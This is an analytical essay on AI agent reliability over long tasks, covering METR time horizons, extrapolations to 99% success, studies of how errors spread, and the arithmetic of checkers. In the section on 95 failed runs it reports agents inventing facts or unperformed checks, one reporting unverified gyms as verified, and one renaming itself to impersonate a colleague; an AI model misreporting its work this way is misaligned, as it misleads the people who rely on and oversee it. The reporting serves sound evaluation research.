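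Rankings can therefore depend on the reliability level. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) collects METR's figures for several models released in 2025. Before GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes, but OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes.

The table compares five models. Both horizons for each model come from the same analysis, because METR's revisions can change a model's figures considerably. For example, o3's 50% horizon was 92 minutes when GPT-5 came out, but Kwa and colleagues give it as 110 minutes. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The last two columns are calculated, and the 99% horizons come from extending a log-logistic curve through each model's pair of horizons.

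| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Extrapolated 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 | 38 seconds |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 | 35 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 | 7 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 | 19 seconds |

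From the first model to the last, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold, while the extrapolated 99% horizon halved. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the tail of the success-rate curve grew longer as models improved.

There are good reasons to doubt the apparent change. METR later revised the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from 27 minutes to 42. When Barry counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio fell from about ten to between four and five, so failures on a few short tasks could account for most of the change.

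In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reads an 80% horizon of four hours from METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview, the next model in the series. With METR's 50% estimate of 16 hours, the ratio would be back to four. But METR could establish only that the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, and if it was really 40 hours, the ratio would still be ten. The published horizons therefore don't clearly show whether the tail has shortened or lengthened.

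### How long 99% takes to follow 50%

If the curve keeps its shape, the delay between 50% and 99% success on tasks of a given length depends only on the length of the tail and the speed of progress. An agent reaches 50% success on eight-hour tasks when its 50% horizon is eight hours. It reaches 99% on the same tasks when its 99% horizon is eight hours, by which time its 50% horizon is far longer. If horizons double every *D* months, the delay is

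delay = D × log₂(50% horizon / 99% horizon)

On the log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.87, the 50% horizon is 197 times the 99% horizon. A 197-fold increase takes about 7.6 doublings, or about 30 months at the recent pace of one doubling every four months. The table applies the same calculation to the other curves and to other reliability levels.

| Success rate on tasks of a given length | Exponential | Log-logistic, β = 0.87 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
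|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 months after 50% | 9 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 11 months | 15 months | 18 months |
| 99% | 24 months | 30 months | 41 months |
| 99.9% | 38 months | 46 months | 63 months |

On the log-logistic curve, each additional nine of reliability takes about 15 months. Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same amount of work therefore holds on this curve if work is measured in calendar time. On the Weibull curve, each nine takes 18 to 23 months.

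METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 50% success on 12-hour tasks in February 2026. The exponential curve projects 99% success on tasks of that length in February 2028, the log-logistic in August 2028 and the Weibull in July 2029, but these dates hold only if the assumptions behind them do.

The 12-hour estimate these dates start from is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true horizon was 66 hours, every date would be about ten months earlier, and if it was 5.3 hours, about five months later. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein on such results: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

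Past results allow a rough check of the calculated 7 to 11 month delay between 50% and 80% success on tasks of the same length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50% success on one-hour tasks in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes just under a year later, close to the upper end of that range. Another model may have passed one hour at 80% slightly earlier, and the two estimates come from different versions of the suite.

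No comparable check exists at 99%. The nearest case is GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and had a 50% horizon of four minutes, according to Lee. Two years later, METR reported that current models succeeded almost every time on tasks shorter than about four minutes. If horizons double every seven months, as they did on average over that period, the three curves predict a delay of 43 to 71 months between 50% and 99% success. The tail might therefore seem much shorter than the curves imply.

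But METR's statement covered all tasks under four minutes, and most of those were single steps that take a person less than 30 seconds. An agent can succeed on almost all tasks under four minutes and still fail several percent of those that take close to four minutes.

### What would break the extrapolation

The calculation assumes a steady doubling time, a fixed shape and a curve that can rise above 99%. Any of these assumptions could fail.

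The doubling time is the best supported of the three. METR found that an exponential trend fitted horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, on which the doubling time keeps shrinking. It has seen no sign of growth levelling off. METR also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on its larger TH1.1 suite and reports that the new estimates generally lay within the old confidence intervals.

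*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested another weakness in METR's analysis, which treats the human time for each task as exactly known even though it may come from only a few successful attempts or an expert's guess. Including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals of models' horizons by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

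If human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. At four months per doubling, that would shift the dates by about five months, whereas choosing the Weibull curve over the exponential adds 17 months to the delay. Forecasts of 99% reliability therefore depend more on the shape of the curve than on the exact level of the horizons.

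The estimated doubling time could still be biased. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them faster than the people who timed the short tasks would. METR would then underestimate how long the hardest tasks are, and growth at the long end would look slower than it is. METR has not released the data needed to test this.

Progress could also speed up. METR investigated how much AI systems accelerate research at Anthropic, and Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its main findings. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with considerable uncertainty.

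If horizons doubled every two months, the delays in the table would halve, and 99% would follow 50% by 12 to 20 months. The Anthropic findings don't directly support that doubling rate, because they concern an index of benchmark scores on well-specified tasks at one company, and the four-month pace already covers part of the same period. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusions.

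A change in the slope of the success-rate curve could matter as much as a change in the pace of progress. If the 12-hour agent's slope rose from 0.87 to 2, its 99% horizon would grow about twentyfold, a gain that would otherwise take about 17 months. If the slope instead fell to 0.61, Zhao's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the delay in reaching 99% reliability would lengthen from 30 to 43 months.

An agent may also fail some tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, which would put a ceiling on its success rate. If that ceiling is 99.5%, as Barry assumes, agents on the log-logistic curve reach 99% reliability at a given task length about 35 months after they reach 50%, compared with 30 months if there is no ceiling. If the ceiling is 99%, they never reach 99%, however long the 50% horizon becomes.

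Something similar could happen with particular kinds of task. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was close to 50%, but to reach 99%, an agent must solve nearly every task that GPT-5 always failed. The date of 99% success then depends on when the hardest few percent of tasks become solvable, and data on the average task may be of little use for predicting that.

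### Progress on OpenAI's own research tasks

METR's suite consists of tasks that researchers wrote or selected for testing, while OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work that the company's researchers delegated to coding agents. The agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

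These four percentages allow a rough comparison with METR's trend. If we treat each group of tasks as a single point at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), we can draw a log-logistic curve through the two points for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Slope β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
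| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 31 seconds | 8 seconds |

Only the first two rows are OpenAI's estimates. The others are calculated, and the 80% and 99% horizons are far shorter than any task in the calculation.

On this reading, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third. Success rose proportionally more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, so the curve became shallower and the extrapolated 99% horizon shrank.

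The result is sensitive to small changes in the data. If success on the longer tasks had reached 30% in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes instead of 16, and the slope would have stayed at about 1. If the slope was really 0.87 in both months, the rise on the shorter tasks corresponds to a doubling of the horizon every 4 months, and the rise on the longer tasks to one every 3.3 months. Near the 50% level, progress on OpenAI's research tasks has therefore roughly kept pace with progress on METR's suite. We would need data from shorter tasks to tell whether the same is true in the tail.

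According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warned that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as models improved. This complicates any comparison over time, because the figures would understate progress if staff now delegate harder work and overstate it if they have learned which jobs agents do well.

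A change in the mix of tasks could have a large effect, because OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks but 25% of tasks that involve writing code to serve finished models. If a fifth of all tasks shifted from writing such code to monitoring, and these success rates held at every task length, average success would rise by 11 percentage points even if the agents did not improve. That is about half of the rise on two-to-four-hour tasks.

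Some of the work counted as successful may also need fixing. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

### Does real work lag behind the benchmarks?

Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in practice, based on his estimates of 80% horizons for companies' own research tasks: about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate includes an upward adjustment because some failures may come from ambiguous or impossible requests or from faulty tools.

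METR hasn't measured the same models, so Naam estimates their benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon roughly doubled with every five points on the index. He gets a horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its internal figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its internal figure.

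Part of the gap comes from different measures of human time, since METR times people new to the code, while a company's researchers already know theirs. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten, but says the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. On issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. At that rate, OpenAI's 16-minute tasks would take contractors between 80 minutes and nearly five hours, which leaves an unexplained factor of about two to seven. The comparison covered only a handful of issues, so it can't settle how much of the gap is real.

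The index also adds uncertainty. If five points equal one doubling, a ten-point error changes the benchmark horizon by a factor of four. METR's 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview is 15 times OpenAI's internal figure. That comparison doesn't rely on the index, but it compares a model from early 2026 with the stronger models OpenAI's researchers were using by October.

The rest of the gap probably reflects differences between the test tasks and real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several that METR acknowledges. All of METR's original tasks can be scored automatically, none involves working with other agents, and few involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes. The lack of penalties matters most for the tail. An agent that breaks something halfway through such a test can often repair it and still pass, while the same error may be irreversible in a live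 system.

Epoch AI's own trial also found that high benchmark scores don't guarantee acceptable work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the capabilities index, on tasks from Epoch's daily work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

If the gap between benchmarks and real work stayed constant, it would only delay progress on real work. At four months per doubling, a 33-fold gap is a delay of 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. The calculation from OpenAI's four percentages supports his claim at the 80% level, where it gives a doubling time of about 19 months, but at the 50% level real work appears to be keeping up with the benchmarks.

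According to Newsroom America, researchers disagree about how to interpret the difference. It could come from a change in the tasks they delegate rather than a lengthening tail. If researchers gave agents more varied work as the year went on, more of the short tasks would be of kinds that agents handle badly, and success on short tasks would rise slowly even if agents were improving at every kind of work. Repeating a fixed set of real tasks with each new model would distinguish between the two explanations.

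### Forecasts of high reliability

The best-known forecast of 80% horizons comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. One version assumed superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. A reader replying to tdo pointed out that the superexponential forecast required four hours by the end of that year and considered GPT-5's result strong evidence against it.

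The reader was right about 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, which set the record for 50% horizons in December, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about a ninth of the forecast. But METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, about five months later than forecast. A few noisy estimates can make the same forecast look refuted or nearly correct, so neither result is much evidence for or against the superexponential model.

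The scenario's later figures are much further from the data. Naam says its fast version had agents completing, by late 2026, software tasks that take people months and, by the end of 2027, tasks that take more than a year. The scenario's authors have since revised their forecasts.

Epoch AI has measured growth of 14 points a year in the capabilities index since late 2024, and TechRadar reports that OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year. If 80% horizons double with every five points, they would double every 4.3 months at the first rate and every 3.7 months at the second. A simple extrapolation from four hours in spring 2026 gives 80% horizons of about 100 to 180 hours by the end of 2027.

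The implied 99% horizon at the end of 2027 depends heavily on the curve: about 5 to 8 hours on the exponential, 2.5 to 4.5 hours on the log-logistic and 35 to 60 minutes on the Weibull. All three use the same 80% forecast, and the present data aren't enough to choose reliably between them. Someone planning to hand over half-day tasks without checks could therefore find the agents ready by then or far from ready.

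Naam's estimate for OpenAI's research tasks implies a longer wait. If the 80% horizon started at 16 minutes in October 2026 and doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in mid-2028. The 99% horizon would reach eight hours between late 2029 and the end of 2030, depending on the curve. If the 80% horizon instead kept doubling only every 19 months, as the rough fit to OpenAI's figures suggests, even that horizon would not reach eight hours until about 2034.

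## How do errors enter and spread during a long run?

A success-rate curve shows how often runs succeed, but not what went wrong in those that failed. Several research groups have therefore studied individual steps to learn how often agents get one wrong, what happens afterward, and whether errors become more likely as the run goes on.

### If every step were independent

The exponential curve corresponds to a task of *N* independent steps that must all succeed. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*^*N*. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 90% of 10-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks.

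The longest task that the agent completes with probability *s* has

N = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can do.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
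| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on a single-step test, but it makes the tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate ten times as long. The task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time is still 69 times the length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, so more accurate steps move the curve without shortening its tail.

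Real agents can do better than *p*^*N* because they sometimes repair their errors. If the agent with 99% accuracy per step repaired half of its errors, it would complete 61% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%.

It is unclear how often models correct their errors without outside help. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest of three models corrected 16.7%. The strongest model was initially right 94% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-3.5, so its errors may have been harder to fix. If the agent in the example corrected errors at GPT-3.5's rate and never spoiled a correct step while looking for them, it would complete 48% of 100-step tasks.

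Agents can also do worse than *p*^*N* if one error makes the next more likely, but not when a single error is fatal, because later errors then make no difference. In that case, for a given total number of errors, clustering raises the success rate by leaving more runs without any. Suppose an agent makes one error per 100-step run on average. If the errors are independent, 37% of runs have none. If they come in bursts of ten, with one burst in every ten runs on average, about 90% of runs have none.

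A chain of errors lowers the success rate further only when the agent could still have completed the task after the first error. When the first error is fatal, success falls below *p*^*N* only if steps become riskier before any error occurs.

### Execution without planning

Longer tasks usually need more planning and knowledge as well as more steps. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that can be made longer without needing more planning or knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30 (invented values), the total goes from 0 to 12 to −18.

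A turn counts as correct if the model changes the total by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong. The run counts as correct only if every turn so far was correct.

The researchers tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and three of Google's Gemma3, without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would not have reached that point until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

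A model's accuracy may fall during a long run because the conversation gets longer or because it contains the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history was completely correct, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy was lower still when the history contained wrong answers, and it kept falling as their share rose. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because models learn to predict how a text is likely to continue, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

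Larger models completed many more turns than smaller ones before making a mistake, but mistakes in their history affected them just as much, if not more.

Self-conditioning can't explain why so few runs were completely correct, because a run stops being completely correct at its first mistake, when there are no earlier mistakes in its history. The decline in the share of completely correct runs has to come from the model's ordinary error rate and the length of the conversation. Self-conditioning matters on tasks where an agent can still recover from a mistake, because it makes further mistakes more likely when the agent needs to recover.

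Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were not affected by earlier mistakes. They could also complete far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in one turn without written reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet could complete 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100 with a 50% chance of making no mistake.

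GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on tasks of 2,100 steps. If its error rate was constant, it made about one error every 3,000 steps and would reach 99% success only on tasks of up to about 30 steps. The 30-step figure is calculated from that assumption, and Sinha and colleagues did not measure it.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) later tested the same Qwen3 models on a task in which the model keeps a counter, writing it down and reading it back at every step, while the experimenter inserts blocks of text into the context. The inserted text harmed the counter far more than the processing of the current item. The information a model has to carry from one step to the next therefore seems more fragile than its ability to do the step itself. The paper also cites an experiment with 196 dependent tool calls in which models lost track of the round number when it was only implicit.

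All of this concerns trivial steps. An agent working on a real project can also store a mistake in a file or a plan, and reasoning before each answer won't necessarily remove it.

### Ten models on realistic tasks

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) compared agents' success rates with *p*^*N* on more realistic work. Ten open-weight models with a standard scaffold attempted 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, three times each. Tasks were grouped by how long they take people. Mean success was 76.3% on short tasks (up to five minutes), 59.8% on medium tasks (up to half an hour), 50.5% on long tasks (up to two hours) and 52.1% on very long tasks (more than two hours).

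Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than *p*^*N* predicts for most models. They treat a medium task as two short tasks in a row and a long task as four. Their two examples are Qwen3 30B on long tasks and Mistral Nemo on medium ones. The table extends the same calculation to other models.

| Model | Short, measured | Medium, predicted | Medium, measured | Long, predicted | Long, measured |
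|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 86% | 93% | 74% | 85% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 57% | 48% | 33% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 56% | 44% | 31% | 37% |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 54% | 53% | 30% | 63% |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 29% | 12% | 8% | 12% |

Six of the ten models did worse than predicted on medium tasks, one of them by less than a percentage point, but eight did better than predicted on long tasks. If the error rate rose steadily with task length, the shortfall should have grown on long tasks.

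The factors of two and four are also rough. A two-hour task takes a person at least 24 times as long as a five-minute one. DeepSeek V3 scored 93% on short tasks and 80% on very long ones. If risk grew in proportion to human time, its score on the very long tasks would have been about 17%.

Part of the reason is that the time a task takes people is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent takes. Agents needed only four to eight tool calls for document tasks that took people 45 to 60 minutes, but 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same length. From short to very long tasks, the average share of a task that agents completed fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

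Khanal and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to agents' tendency to persist in an error instead of recovering. But *p*^*N* is already calculated as if agents never recover, so persistence alone can't push success below it. It could do so indirectly if agents often repaired their errors on short tasks but were less able to repair them on longer ones.

As further evidence of linked errors, the paper reports how often agents failed before completing the first subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, this share rose from 1% of runs on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. An agent that fails at the first subtask has had little time to build up errors, so it seems at least as likely that the long tasks were harder from the start. The researchers also ended runs that used more than 120,000 tokens of input, a limit that runs on long tasks were more likely to reach.

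The paper's measure of breakdowns has problems too. To detect "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress, Khanal and colleagues flagged runs where the choice of tools became unusually varied over five consecutive calls. Their threshold amounts to using at least four different tools in those five calls. A capable agent may do this for good reasons, and an agent stuck repeating one call would never trigger it. On very long tasks, they flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, although both models were among the most successful on those tasks.

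### Does the hazard rate rise?

Two other studies varied the number of steps more directly. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens short tasks by inserting steps or joining several tasks together. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet attempted web, operating-system, database and robotics tasks in more than 3,100 runs. In every domain, success dropped sharply once tasks had more than a few parts.

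A sharp drop could reflect a rising hazard rate. If so, each added level of difficulty should remove a larger share of the remaining successes. The paper gives exact figures for the robotics tasks, in which two simulated arms handle coloured cubes.

| Level | GPT-5-mini, success | Share of successes lost since previous level | Claude 4 Sonnet, success | Share of successes lost since previous level |
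|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | – | 96% | – |
| 2 | 41% | 56% | 26% | 73% |
| 3 | 26% | 36% | 11% | 57% |
| 4 | 7% | 71% | 4% | 67% |

Neither model shows a steady rise. The robotics tasks are also of little use for studying how errors spread during a run, because the model wrote its whole plan before the arms moved and received no feedback.

In the web and operating-system domains, Wang, Bai and colleagues built longer tasks only from short ones that GPT-5-mini had completed in every baseline attempt. Some of those successes were probably luck, which would make the first drop in success rate look larger than it was. They used a language model to classify the failures, and conclude from its labels that planning errors and forgotten instructions become more prominent as tasks get longer. Two people who labelled 40 of the failed runs agreed with each other fairly well.

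In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on four kinds of artificial task, such as tracking account balances through a series of operations. On the longer tasks, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third. Mittal takes this as evidence that the hazard rate rises.

But the average includes runs that had already gone wrong, and in these tasks one wrong balance usually makes the later ones wrong too. A constant hazard rate would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making its first error at each step and gets everything wrong after that. Over a 30-step run, its average accuracy falls from 90% in the first ten steps to 60% in the last ten. Measuring the hazard rate requires counting only the runs that are still correct at each step.

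Mittal's other results provide better evidence. In one task, an agent has to follow a hidden chain of nodes for a set number of links, with each node revealing the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with eight links and 13% of runs with 16. If the hazard rate were constant, doubling the length would have squared the success rate, giving 76%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 67% to zero and DeepSeek-V3 from 67% to 27%. A constant hazard rate predicts about 45% for both.

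Weaker models did not follow this pattern. GPT-4o-mini fell from 20% to 7%, slightly better than the predicted 4%, and Qwen2.5-7B improved from 13% to 33%. All the published rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each figure comes from only about 15 runs. Qwen2.5-72B's drop is too large to be explained by chance, but it comes from a single artificial task in which the agent has to keep count of its position. Mittal also reports that 21% of runs across the study contained output that the software couldn't read as a valid action, and that this happened more often on longer tasks.

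Like the signs of a rising hazard in METR's repeated runs, then, these appear in part of the data and not in the rest.

Mittal also tested whether long contexts cause the drop in success on longer tasks, by giving models a shortened history of the task. Success then fell faster with task length, and Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters and the length of the context does not. But shortening the history also removed the model's own earlier reasoning, which may have been useful, so the result is compatible with Sinha and colleagues' finding that a long history lowers accuracy even when everything in it is correct. The result does suggest that cutting the history to save money can make an agent less reliable.

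### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

Errors are harder to locate in realistic tasks than in a running sum. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up in the directory, and sent the question to somebody else. It then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

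Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use this run to illustrate how a failure can begin long before anyone notices it. They then trace the origins of 95 other failed runs from six multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents with different roles exchange messages. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts to answer research questions. For each of the 95 runs, an AI annotator read the whole record and identified the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure.

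In the Who&When runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, the most common kind of fault (42%) was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent invented something, such as a fact or the result of a check it had never made. Misread or overlooked observations accounted for 11%.

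Faults this early do not fit a hazard rate that rises during a run. If the hazard rate were constant and agents completed half of such tasks, the median fault in failed runs would come 42% of the way through. A median of 18% would fit a constant hazard rate only if agents completed about 2–3% of the tasks.

But two features of the data make faults look early. The annotator had to choose the earliest fault that mattered, and a run may continue long after it goes wrong, as the 81 turns of waiting show. In the Who&When runs, human annotators had separately marked the step where a correction would have prevented the failure. The AI annotator chose the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. Wang, Wen and colleagues also cite an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs, in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

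In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), the agents could see this evidence but did not act on it. In 41 runs they never mentioned it, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent whose job was to verify a list of nearby gyms noted that the distances were simulated but still reported the gyms as verified.

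Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded to some sign of trouble in 34, usually by retrying or changing the plan. None of these responses completely removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the underlying mistaken belief, so the agents returned to the same loop in a different form.

These figures come only from failed runs. If agents notice contrary evidence and fix the error, the run will often succeed and be left out of the sample. The 88% therefore overstates how often agents ignore such evidence in general, and a complete absence of successful repairs is less surprising than it sounds. The records do contain some repairs. In most of the 11 runs where the AI annotator chose a later step than the human annotators, the agents had fixed the error the humans marked and failed because of a different one.

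Anthropic's Claude did the annotation. No human checked its records, although the researchers compared its choice of step with the existing human labels. They expect a human check would change some of the fault-type labels. Multi-agent systems can also fail in ways a single agent can't. In ten runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the agents that answered never saw the real question.

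Another finding comes from a text search of the Who&When records, so it does not depend on the AI annotator. In 26 of the 58 runs by a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers blamed one of the other agents for 21 of these failures. Longer runs make more requests, so faults of this kind could make long tasks less reliable even if the agents never made a mistake.

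Stored mistakes can also outlast a run. *SEAR* (2026) describes robot-control agents that save lessons for later sessions. One agent wrote a program to detect whether the robot had placed an object correctly, and calibrated it on 16 attempts. Three of those attempts had failed, and in all three the object happened not to have moved. The program later reported success in 699 attempts, and 91% of those reports were wrong.

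The agent had recorded as fact that the program was reliable, so it trusted the program in every later session, and 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. This run scored 4.6% overall, while two others with the same setup but without the faulty program scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Scores in these experiments often vary widely between identical setups, so the program may not account for the whole gap.

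Going back to an earlier point in a run often isn't enough to fix an error, because faults persist in plans and beliefs. Claude judged that restoring the agents' own state from just before the fault would have sufficed in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a rule about when to stop, so a restart would have repeated it. An independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the error in 74% of the runs. These are judgements from the records, and Wang, Wen and colleagues did not rerun any tasks with such a judge.

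## How much reliability can checking add?

An agent that is right half the time can still supply mostly correct work if a checker catches its errors before anyone relies on them. A perfect checker can make even a 10% success rate worthwhile. Real checkers accept some wrong outputs, and the gain in reliability depends mainly on how many they accept.

Checking usually works as a loop. The agent produces an output, such as a code change or a report, and a checker accepts or rejects it. The checker may be a test suite, a proof assistant, another model or a person. Accepted outputs go to the user. After a rejection, either the agent tries again or a person takes over the task.

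### The accepted-output formula

Let *p* be the probability that an output is correct and *t* the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts. (In earlier formulas, *t* stood for human time.) The false-accept rate *a* is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The checker then accepts a correct output with probability *p·t* and a wrong one with probability *(1 − p)·a*, so the share of accepted outputs that are correct is

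p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·a)

Suppose an agent with a 50% success rate produces 1,000 outputs and the checker accepts 95% of the correct ones, or 475. If the checker's false-accept rate is 10%, it also accepts 50 of the 500 wrong outputs, so 475 of the 525 accepted outputs (90%) are correct. Lowering the false-accept rate to 1% reduces the accepted wrong outputs to five and raises the share of accepted outputs that are correct to 99%.

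The table gives the share for other success rates, with *t* still at 95%.

| Agent's success rate | a = 25% | a = 10% | a = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 79% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 30% | 51% | 91% |

The checker multiplies the odds that an output is correct by *t/a*. Since *t* can't exceed 1, large gains have to come from a lower false-accept rate. A checker that rejects half of all correct outputs but accepts only 0.5% of wrong ones would also bring the 50% agent to 99%, though it would reject about three quarters of the agent's outputs.

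Without a check, the agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon and a slope of 0.87 has an extrapolated 99% horizon of 3.7 minutes. If we count only accepted outputs, the 99% horizon rises to 49 minutes when the checker accepts 10% of wrong outputs, and to more than 11 hours when it accepts 1%. A good enough checker could remove almost the whole tail, at least for the outputs it accepts.

That calculation assumes the same *t* and *a* at every task length, which is doubtful. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic and human grading of mathematical solutions and found that false positives were more common on harder problem sets. If longer tasks behave like harder ones, the checker is least reliable on the longest tasks, where it is most needed.

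### The limits of retrying

If an agent has the same chance of success on every task, retrying after a rejection gets more tasks accepted but doesn't change the share of accepted outputs that are correct. The share does change if there are tasks the agent can never solve. Every output on such a task is wrong, and a checker with false-accept rate *a* will accept one within *n* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*. If *a* is 1%, this probability is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. If *a* is 10%, it is about 65% after ten.

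The next table is for an agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half. It shows the share of accepted outputs that are correct, again with *t* at 95%.

| Attempts allowed | a = 10% | a = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 79% | 97% |
| 10 | 61% | 91% |
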